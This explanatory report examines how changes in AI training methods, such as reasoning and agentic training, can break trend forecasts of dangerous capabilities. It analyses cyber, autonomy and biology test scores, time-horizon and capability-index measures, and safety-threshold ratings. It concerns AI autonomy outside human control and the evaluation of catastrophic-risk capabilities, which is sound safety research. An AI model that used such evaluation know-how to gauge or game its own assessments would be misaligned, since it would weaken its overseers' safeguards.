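# How changes in AI training methods break forecasts of dangerous capabilities

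## Training methods, danger tests and trend forecasts

AI developers and governments try to estimate when AI systems will become able to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or working for long periods outside human control. They usually measure a series of past systems on a set of tests, draw a line through the results and extend it. But developers have changed their training methods several times, and a line fitted to older systems may not fit those trained with a new method. A new method could raise scores suddenly, change how fast they rise, or leave the trend unchanged.

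Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that take in and produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters and takes a lot of computing power, or "compute". A *training paradigm* is the main way developers turn compute into capability in a given period.

### How training changed between 2019 and 2025

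Until about 2022, most progress came from larger *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Researchers found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as parameters, text and compute grew together. These "scaling laws" gave forecasters a reason to trust extrapolated trends, although the laws alone don't show when a model will be able to do a particular task.

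A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably carry out requests, so developers trained it further. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is rewarded for responses that the second model rates highly. OpenAI used both techniques for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT that November.

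Developers next gave their models tools. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and repeats this until the task ends or the budget runs out. ReAct, an influential design from October 2022, has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions. During 2023 developers connected their models to search engines, code interpreters and other programs. A scaffold can improve a system's performance without changing the model's parameters.

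In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available *reasoning model*. Developers train such models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of working before they answer. (Some accounts, such as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, start the era with the full o1 model of December 2024.) The training method is *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version openly when it released its R1 model in January 2025. As Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains, DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers, not for good intermediate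 steps, yet R1 still developed long chains of reasoning.

Those chains also gave developers a use for more *inference compute*, the computing power a model uses while answering rather than during training. Longer chains brought sharply diminishing returns in older models, such as the original GPT-4, that were prompted to work step by step. After the new training, according to Epoch AI, longer chains improved answers predictably. The new training stage was cheap at first. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning phase of R1, while leading developers often spend tens of millions on pretraining one model. A forecaster who tracked only total training compute would hardly have noticed the extra stage.

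From 2025, developers extended the same approach to *agentic training*, in which a model practises multi-step tasks by using tools and seeing the results. OpenAI's deep research, a web-browsing agent released in February 2025, was an early product of this training. A scaffold alone lets a model use tools without having practised with them during training.

None of these methods replaced the earlier ones. A reasoning model still starts from pretraining, and an agent usually runs inside a scaffold, so the dates mark when each method became prominent. To compare a new technique with increases in scale alone, researchers use the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement in score without the technique.

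### Thresholds and the tests that stand in for them

A *dangerous capability threshold* is a level of skill at which a developer or government says extra safeguards are needed, such as tighter security around the model's parameters or limits on who may use it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capabilities. If a model reaches a threshold earlier than forecast, its developer could therefore lack the safeguards it needs.

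Thresholds usually describe an ability in words, such as substantially helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testing that ability directly would risk causing the harm, so evaluators use indirect tests. A common cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Biology evaluators ask models to plan experiments or find faults in laboratory procedures, and compare the answers with those of specialists. More expensive studies compare volunteers who work with a model to volunteers who work without one. Autonomy tests require a model to use tools to complete long tasks in software engineering and machine learning research.

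A stand-in can understate or overstate the danger. A low score may reflect weak *elicitation*, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and fine-tuning. A high score may not carry over to real conditions, where targets have defenders and laboratory work needs practical skill. Automatic scoring also complicates comparisons between training paradigms, because it suits the same kind of task that reinforcement learning needs, one with a result that a program can check. A new method could thus raise test scores by more than it raises ability at tasks with less clear-cut results.

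Evaluators have begun to address this. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. For one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

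Even a good measurement may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR on her colleagues' investigation into how much AI systems were speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra compared their report with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed already to have been crossed. This was her own interpretation of a threshold defined in words. To predict a date, a forecaster has to replace such a threshold with a number on some scale, and the literature mostly uses two scales.

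### The time horizon

METR's *time horizon* measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily run for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

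Kwa and colleagues built the measure from 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to thirty hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions. The researchers collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had no timings and used their own estimates.

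They then ran each model, inside a scaffold, about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. To these results they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so the fitted h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For 80%, β times the bracket must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a fivefold gap implies a β of about 0.86.

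Finally, the researchers fitted a trend by regressing the logarithm of each leading model's horizon on the date its developer announced the model. A straight line therefore means a constant doubling time, which was about seven months in their data for 2019 to 2025. The announcement can come well after the developer has finished training the model.

Three features of the measure limit what forecasters can conclude from it. First, the human timings come from people new to the task. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, so a horizon of eight hours represents much less than a day of an experienced employee's work. Second, models did worse on "messier" tasks, which lack clear feedback or a tidy specification, than on other tasks of the same length. Third, a 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results.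 METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimate is least reliable at the top of the range, where few tasks are hard enough for the model to fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the suite and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the estimates for existing models moved somewhat. The suite soon had too few long tasks again. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, received an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The revision of November 2026 adds much longer tasks.

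### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The second scale addresses a different problem. Most benchmarks, or standard tests, cover a narrow range of difficulty. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, at which point the benchmark no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale by using models that were tested on more than one of them. If an old and a middling model have both taken an easy test, and the middling model and a new one have both taken a hard test, the old and new models can be compared through the middling one.

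The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the continuously updated version, a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Its equation has almost the same form as the one for the time horizon:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The time horizon bases difficulty on how long humans take to do the tasks, while the ECI estimates it from the models' results, together with all the C and α values.

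Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. The same gain in underlying capability can therefore look abrupt on one test and gradual on another, which is one reason a sudden rise on a single benchmark is poor evidence of a sudden rise in overall capability.

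Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every quantity rather than a single best value. It reports each model's mean with a 90% interval, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change the predicted scores, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, it estimates the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 126, with an interval from 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162.

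The ECI calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any straight-line trend in ECI over time comes from the data. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. It also warns that a model's ECI can change when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested that model.

The index's main simplification is to represent capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really one quantity, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If a training method mostly improves mathematics and code, how much it raises the index depends partly on how many of the index's benchmarks test those skills.

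### From a trend to a crossing date

The *crossing date* is the date on which a forecast says a model will reach a given threshold. Take a scale on which past progress looks like a straight line: ECI points, or the logarithm of the time horizon. Let y₀ be today's score, y∗ the threshold and b the growth per month. After w months the projected score is y₀ + bw. Setting this equal to y∗ gives the wait:

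w = (y∗ − y₀) / b

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour and the threshold is 40 hours, a working week. The time horizon must double about 5.3 times (the base-2 logarithm of 40) to reach the threshold. That would take about 37 months if it doubles every seven months, or about 21 months if it doubles every four.

A *trend break* is a lasting change in the relation between time (or computing power) and measured capability. In a *level shift*, scores jump once and then grow at the old rate, b. A jump of size J before the crossing brings the crossing date forward by J/b, whether the threshold is near or far. With one doubling every seven months, a jump of one doubling brings it forward by seven months.

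In a *slope change*, the growth rate changes, and the time saved in reaching a threshold increases with how far the threshold is above the current level. The table compares the two kinds of break for the 40-hour threshold and a 160-hour threshold.

| Course of the trend | Wait for 40 hours | Wait for 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling per 7 months throughout | 37 months | 51 months |
| Same rate, with a jump of one doubling today | 30 months | 44 months |
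| One doubling per 4 months from today | 21 months | 29 months |
| One doubling per 7 months for a year, then one per 4 | 26 months | 34 months |

The two kinds of break are hard to tell apart soon after they happen, because a few high scores fit either. But they lead to forecasts that differ by nine months at the nearer threshold and fifteen months at the farther one. Forecasters can also allow for future breaks by treating their timing and size as random.

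Time is only a proxy for what drives progress. Suppose scores depend on training compute, so that y = a + cx, where x is the logarithm of compute and grows by g per month. Scores then grow by b = cg per month. A new technique might raise a, which is a level shift. If its compute-equivalent gain is k, it raises scores by J = c log k and saves log k / g months, the time ordinary growth in compute would have taken to deliver the same improvement. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a tenfold gain would save about 20 months. A technique might instead raise c, so that each further multiplication of compute improves scores more than before. Or it might add an input that the equation lacks, as reasoning models did with inference compute. Scores then depend on how much compute a user devotes to each answer as well as on how the developer trained the model.

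This third possibility, a change in how inputs map to scores, may not bend the line over time, because a better technique could arrive just as growth in compute slows, and the two effects could cancel. The line can also steepen without a new method if developers spend faster, which raises g. We therefore cannot identify the cause of a break from dates alone.

Measurement error can also look like a break in the trend. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. At the slower rate above, that is a 26-month range in the forecast date for crossing a threshold. Forecasters reduce the problem by starting from the fitted line rather than the latest model. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the level of any one model, because errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction, since an unusually easy or hard set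 of tasks affects them all.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their formula to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of human work. They chose this threshold because new employees start to become productive after about that long, and because a system with such a horizon might be capable of catastrophic harm. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounts for the limited number of tasks, runs and models, but not for future changes in the trend or the gap between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty. A *backtest*, which fits a forecasting method to earlier data and scores it on later data, can reveal such omissions only if the later data include a break in the trend. As possible causes of a break, the researchers named agentic training and the automation of AI research, which they thought were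 more likely to speed the trend up, and limits on the growth of compute, which could slow it down.

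## Cyber, autonomy and biology test scores before and after reasoning training

OpenAI publishes a "system card", a report on its safety tests, with each major model. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to measured risk, originally rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rated GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, Low for both cyberattack and biological threats. Over the next year and a half, OpenAI raised its ratings for cyber, biology and autonomy five times.

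| Date | Category | New level | First model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Biology | Medium | o1-preview |
| January 2025 | Autonomy | Medium | o3-mini |
| February 2025 | Cyber | Medium | deep research |
| July 2025 | Biology | High | ChatGPT agent |
| February 2026 | Cyber | High | GPT-5.3-Codex |

All five models had reasoning training, but the dates mark rating decisions on a coarse scale, and some of those decisions were precautions. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The cyber rating of February 2026 first applied to a coding model. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported the same level of safeguards for a general-purpose model for the first time. Second-hand accounts of the ratings also contain errors. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean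 and Lifland, 2025) lists o1-preview as Medium for cyber and Low for biology, which reverses OpenAI's ratings.

The underlying test scores are a better guide to whether ability jumped.

### Capture-the-flag scores at OpenAI

In a May 2025 summary on the website AI Digest, Binksmith and colleagues reported that o1 scored 23% on OpenAI's professional capture-the-flag challenges, o3 58% and deep research 70%. OpenAI's own reports support the figure for o3 but not the one for o1. According to those reports, the 70% includes answers that the model looked up.

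OpenAI tests its models on challenges from hacking competitions, sorted by the knowledge they require. The model works in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common attack tools, where it can run commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. A challenge counts as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI first tested GPT-4o on 172 challenges, with ten attempts at each, and it solved 1% of the professional ones. Every later result in the table uses twelve attempts.

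| Model | Date | Reasoning model? | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | No | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | Yes | 43% | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview, revised test | Dec 2024 | Yes | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Yes | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | Yes | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | No | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| deep research, no browsing | Feb 2025 | Yes | 82% | 55% | 47% |
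| o3, no browsing | Apr 2025 | Yes | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The first reasoning model raised the professional score by only a few points. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, from September 2024, reports that a near-final version of o1-preview solved 2.5% of the professional challenges and the final version solved 7.3%, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. Most of the solutions found by o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen.

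Three months later, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which covers the full o1 model, reported a score of 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the difference from its earlier results to an updated evaluation method. A forecaster who compared the two reports without noticing the new method would have seen the professional score more than double.

The full o1 model did slightly worse than o1-preview in that round. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argues instead that OpenAI failed to elicit o1's abilities and may not have tested the model it released, though OpenAI described the tested version as near-final. If o1's true score was higher, the later rise was smaller than it looks. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* suggests that it was higher. It reports that deep research, even without browsing,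 scored nearly three times as high as o1 on collegiate challenges. Since deep research scored 55%, o1 would have scored about 19%, rather than the 13% reported in December. A similar discrepancy between o1 results might explain why AI Digest gives 23% for the professional set.

The large rise came in early 2025. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from the end of January, reported a professional score of 21%. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April, reported 59% for o3 and 41% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI credited the gain to better tool use and to the models' ability to use long attempts. The rise fits the spread of agentic training better than the first step to reasoning models seven months earlier.

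OpenAI also changed how it ran the tests over the same months. It fixed bugs in fewer than 10% of the challenges. It had capped o1 and o3-mini at 60 rounds of tool use but mentioned no cap for deep research or o3. It also began to run each challenge sixteen times and compute the twelve-attempt score over "the best set of rollouts", which may have given later models a few extra attempts. These changes are probably too small to explain a rise of 38 points. But it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the rise came from practice with tools rather than from a newer base model or more reinforcement learning of any kind.

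The most informative contrast is with GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model without reasoning training that OpenAI released within weeks of deep research and tested by the same procedure. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that it solved 2% of the professional challenges, against 47% for deep research without browsing. On the easier sets, GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1, solving 53% of the high-school challenges and 16% of the collegiate ones. Larger pretraining therefore seems to have helped about as much as early reasoning training on the easier challenges, but barely helped on the professional ones. A forecaster who extrapolated professional-challenge scores from pretrained models alone would have missed nearly all of the rise.

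The 70% for deep research needs a separate correction, because the challenges were public and the model, with web access, often found published solutions or even the hidden string itself. When OpenAI removed attempts in which the model had found hints or answers online, the single-attempt success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional challenges and from 56.8% to 39% on collegiate ones. The remaining attempts with browsing were no more successful, within the margin of error, than attempts without it. So 47% is the figure to compare with other models, and o3 scored higher than that. This order makes sense, because deep research runs on an early version of o3, according to OpenAI's *Deep research*, the web edition of the card.

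### Why the middle of a percentage scale looks steep

A percentage score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. If ability grows steadily, the score moves slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The S-shaped curve used for both the time horizon and the ECI has this property. Write the score as p = σ(z), where z measures how far the model's ability lies above the difficulty of the test. The steepness of the curve is then

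dp/dz = p(1 − p)

This equals 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.05 at a score of 5%, so the same small gain in ability adds roughly five times as many percentage points to a score of 50% as to a score of 5%.

Converting each score back to z, which statisticians call the log-odds, removes the distortion:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Scores on the professional challenges rose about as much from GPT-4o to o1-preview as from o1 to o3 when measured in log-odds, though the first gain looks much smaller in percentages. The first step, from 1% to 7.3%, was about 2.1 units, and the second, from 13% to 59%, was about 2.3. Each step took about four months, counting from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI changed its testing method between September and December 2024, which shifted o1-preview's score by 0.9 units, more than the 0.6-unit difference between o1 and o3-mini.

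Log-odds have a weakness too, because small changes in score shift them a lot when scores are very low. One percent of the professional set is only one or two challenges, so a single lucky solution could have moved GPT-4o's log-odds by more than half a unit.

Allowing repeated attempts makes the middle of the curve even steeper. If a model has a chance q of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^12. Raising q from 1% to 5% raises that chance from 11% to 46%. A model's twelve-attempt score can therefore rise a lot while the model still fails most individual attempts.

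GPT-4.5 still lags behind the reasoning models when scores are converted to log-odds. The professional score rose by about 0.7 log-odds units in the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and by about 5 in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. The conversion does change the apparent timing of the gains. In percentages, ability appears to change little until early 2025 and then leap, whereas in log-odds it began climbing with the first reasoning model and continued at a similar pace.

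The series also has only one model from before September 2024, too few to measure the rate of progress before the change. Other evidence covers a longer period but in less detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models handled apprentice-level cyber tasks, those for people with less than a year's experience, in 2023. Models first completed expert-level tasks, which typically need ten or more years of experience, in 2025. These two milestones are too far apart to show whether progress was steady or jumped in late 2024.

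### Cybench and simulated network attacks

Cybench is a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours to solve each task. Binksmith and colleagues report scores of 35% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, and 45% for o1, as measured by the US AI Safety Institute.

In a set of 40 tasks, these scores amount to 14 and 18 solutions. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so a gap of 10 is weak evidence of any improvement. The models also come from different companies and have different base models. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested o1 on cyber, biology and software development before its release. They report having access for a limited period, which left little time to adapt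 tools and prompts to a new kind of model. If anything, this would have lowered o1's score. The Cybench result is thus consistent with OpenAI's own series, in which the first reasoning models brought a modest gain in the raw percentage.

Capture-the-flag challenges test one well-defined problem at a time, and each is guaranteed to contain a weakness. To get closer to a real intrusion, evaluators build simulated networks in which the attacker has to explore, choose targets and link several steps. OpenAI introduced two such scenarios in April 2025, one modelled on a small online retailer and one simpler. It tested models with no help, with a rough plan as a hint, and with partial solution code, making 30 attempts at the retailer scenario and 16 at the simpler one in each condition. No model completed either scenario with no help or with only the rough plan. With partial solution code, o3 and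 o4-mini completed both fairly reliably, while o1 and o3-mini completed only the simpler one.

A year later, models were completing a longer exercise unaided, the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had finished it.

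Gradual progress could produce a jump from zero to 30% on a test that scores only complete attacks. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps with the same probability s, independently of the others. It then completes all 32 with probability s^32, which is about 3% when s is 90% and about 27% when s is 96%. A model with a 3% chance of success would fail all ten of its runs about 70% of the time, so evaluators would usually record zero for it.

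Real steps differ in difficulty, and a single new skill could remove the obstacle that stopped every earlier model. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators need to know how far the failed runs got. OpenAI tracked milestones within its own scenarios and found partial progress that the pass rates did not show. In the simpler scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone unaided but did not carry out the final exploit. Milestones recorded for successive models would be a better basis for a trend than the date of the first complete attack.

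Ten runs also can't rank the two models. A difference of one success is well within chance.

### Software and research tasks

OpenAI raised its autonomy rating from Low to Medium with o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, because of the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public code repositories. The model receives the code and a problem description and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems and tested o3-mini in two ways.

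| Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Agentless | 48% |
| o3-mini, release candidate | Agentless | 39% |
| o3-mini, slightly different version | OpenAI's internal tools | 61% |

Agentless is a public scaffold that guides a model through a fixed procedure to produce a candidate code change. OpenAI's new internal scaffold lets the model edit files and debug repeatedly. Under Agentless, o3-mini scored 9 points lower than o1, which OpenAI had rated Low. OpenAI based o3-mini's higher rating on its result with the internal scaffold.

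The scoring differed too. With Agentless, OpenAI made five tries per problem and averaged only those that yielded a usable change. With its own tools, it averaged all four tries, which is a stricter rule. So the increase came from some combination of better tools and a slightly different version of the model, and it could have come earlier if OpenAI had built the tools sooner. A model like o1 might also have scored higher with them, but OpenAI did not report that comparison. With the newer setup, deep research later scored 68% in OpenAI's card, and a version of o3 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests scored 71%. GPT-4.5 scored 38%, only slightly more than GPT-4o, and OpenAI rated it Low.

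The largest relative gains on SWE-bench came before reasoning models. When the original benchmark was released in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the problems. Claude 2 was given only the files picked by a keyword search, which often missed the relevant ones, and it wrote its change without running any code. In spring 2024 GPT-4 resolved about 12.5% inside SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it search, edit and test code. On the newer Verified set, whose problems human engineers had checked, the best published result rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and to 70% by May 2025, according to Binksmith and colleagues. The early rise from 2% to 12.5% is about 1.9 units in log-odds, compared with about 0.6 for the later rise from 55% to 70%. The two versions of the test aren't interchangeable, but the comparison shows that tools and agents had already produced a steep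 climb by the time o1 appeared. Dating a break to September 2024 would attribute part of that older trend to reasoning training.

UK AISI's broader figures, which also span both changes, show that models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% two years later.

Evaluators did not at first see a jump in autonomy from reasoning models. METR tested o1-preview for a few days before its release. According to OpenAI's summary, o1-preview did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's basic scaffold because it struggled to use the tools and respond to feedback. After METR adapted the scaffold, for example by having the model choose among several proposed actions, the two performed about equally well. An early version of the full o1 also did worse than a public model in the basic scaffold. OpenAI reports that in the adapted scaffold it did better than that model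 and about as well as people with a two-hour limit on each task. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as wrong use of the tools.

Poor elicitation can delay a jump in test scores as well as hide one. Models had the reasoning ability in September 2024, but part of it showed up in agent tests only after developers trained models to use tools or adapted the tools to the models. An extreme case is OpenAI's test of whether a model can reproduce code changes made by the company's own employees. OpenAI recorded 0% for o3-mini, which kept trying to call a tool that did not exist. Three months later, OpenAI recorded 44% for o3 and said the likely reason was better instruction-following and tool use. Much of this apparent leap in research ability may come from the removal of one formatting error.

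RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning research problems, includes a direct comparison with people. A score of 1 matches an engineer's reference solution. The human participants were skilled machine learning engineers, and their median score was 0.66 with eight hours per problem but only 0.05 with two. Binksmith and colleagues list the best AI results at the end of 2024:

| Model | Attempts and time | Score | Estimated cost |
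|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 128 of 30 minutes | 0.39 | $1,500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 128 of 30 minutes | 0.61 | $1,300 |
| o1-preview | 16 of 2 hours | 0.60 | $600 |

Each score counts only the best attempt. The reasoning model o1-preview matched but did not exceed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a different scaffold, half the total running time and about half the cost. Claude's upgrade had raised its score by 0.22 with the scaffold unchanged, and it did not make Claude a reasoning model. By spring 2025 the reasoning model o4-mini had passed the human median with the same budget as o1-preview, 32 total hours per problem, though METR averaged that result over five tasks instead of seven. Since o1-preview was already close to the median, this looks more like continued progress than a break in the trend.

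Gains were uneven even among reasoning models. PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research from scratch, a long and loosely specified task. OpenAI found that o4-mini scored 24%, one point above o1, and o3 scored only 18%. Over the same few months, the professional capture-the-flag score rose from 13% to 59%. This contrast supports the suspicion that the new training helps most on short tasks with a clear test of success. It is also a reason not to assume that a jump on one autonomy test will appear on another.

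### Biology questions

Biology was the first of the three categories in which OpenAI raised its rating after the change, from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for o1-preview. OpenAI judged that the new model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It did not think the model could enable non-experts, who would still lack laboratory skills.

Part of the evidence came from 44 biology experts, who judged thousands of pairs of answers, each with one from a model and one from a specialist who had used the internet. They preferred GPT-4o's answer for accuracy 51.5% of the time and o1-preview's 72.4%. OpenAI used versions without the final safety training because the released models refuse many of the questions. The improvement between these two successive models is clear, but the comparison can't show that reasoning training caused it. OpenAI also rated GPT-4.5 Medium for these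 risks, although it had no reasoning training.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied a second test of 350 unpublished questions about practical problems in virology, some with images. With one correct choice per question, GPT-4o scored 41% and o1 scored 59%. GPT-4.5 scored 56%, so a larger pretrained model achieved most of o1's gain over GPT-4o without reasoning training. OpenAI measured 53% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. With web access, deep research scored 55% in its released form and 62% in the version without safety training. OpenAI considered these gains from browsing genuine because the answers were not online.

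None of these results shows a gap like the one between 2% and 47% in capture-the-flag. The rise from 41% to 59% is only 0.7 units of log-odds, because percentages change most per unit of log-odds near 50%. Knowledge seems to matter more for these questions than extended planning does, which would explain why larger pretraining helped. GPT-4.5 and deep research both scored 72% on a test of obscure laboratory know-how, which fits that explanation. Reasoning models had a small lead when OpenAI asked for written solutions to faulty laboratory protocols. GPT-4.5 scored 18%, o1 24% and deep research 28%, while the median expert scored 42%. With 108 questions, the gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 is about six or seven answers.

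The better-known Virology Capabilities Test also covers practical laboratory problems but is harder. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%. This compares only one model with people, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models suddenly overtook the experts in 2025. On SecureBio's set of 350 questions, the average human score was 40%, and GPT-4o had already scored slightly higher before OpenAI released any reasoning model. The date on which models overtake people depends heavily on which people, questions and format evaluators choose.

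In February 2025, five months before its move to High, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. It repeated the warning in April with o3, whose ratings stayed below High, and applied the level to ChatGPT agent in July. The rating went up in one step, but the scores behind it had risen over several models. Some tests had also stopped being useful, and by early 2025 the company's long-form questions on biological threats were close to saturation.

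### A laboratory trial with novices

The High threshold is about helping novices, which question sets can't measure directly. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some used AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

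This is the most direct evidence available on the question the biology ratings address, and it counts against treating o3's lead over virologists as an equal rise in danger. Novices with access to models from the generation that beat specialists on written problems still almost always failed. They may have asked the wrong questions, misapplied good advice or lacked manual skill, and multiple-choice tests don't measure any of these problems.

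But the trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the full sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. By a simple calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better with AI, though this range is approximate because so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

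The trial also can't show whether reasoning training broke a trend. It compared participants with and without models in a single period, and no group used models from before reasoning training. Even a clear benefit would have shown only that models help, and a repeat with newer models would give the first two points of a trend. The problem with the 32-step cyberattack also applies here, because success on the long sequence was rare. If AI help gradually makes a novice more reliable at each step, the completion rate could stay close to zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

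## Comparisons that isolate the effect of a training method

OpenAI's scores from before and after the first reasoning models come from systems that differ in several ways. Besides being trained differently, a newer model is often built on a different base model, given better tools and scored on a revised test. To measure the effect of the training method, researchers need either two systems that differ only in how they were trained, or an estimate of what the old method would have achieved with more compute.

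### Measuring a technique in units of training compute

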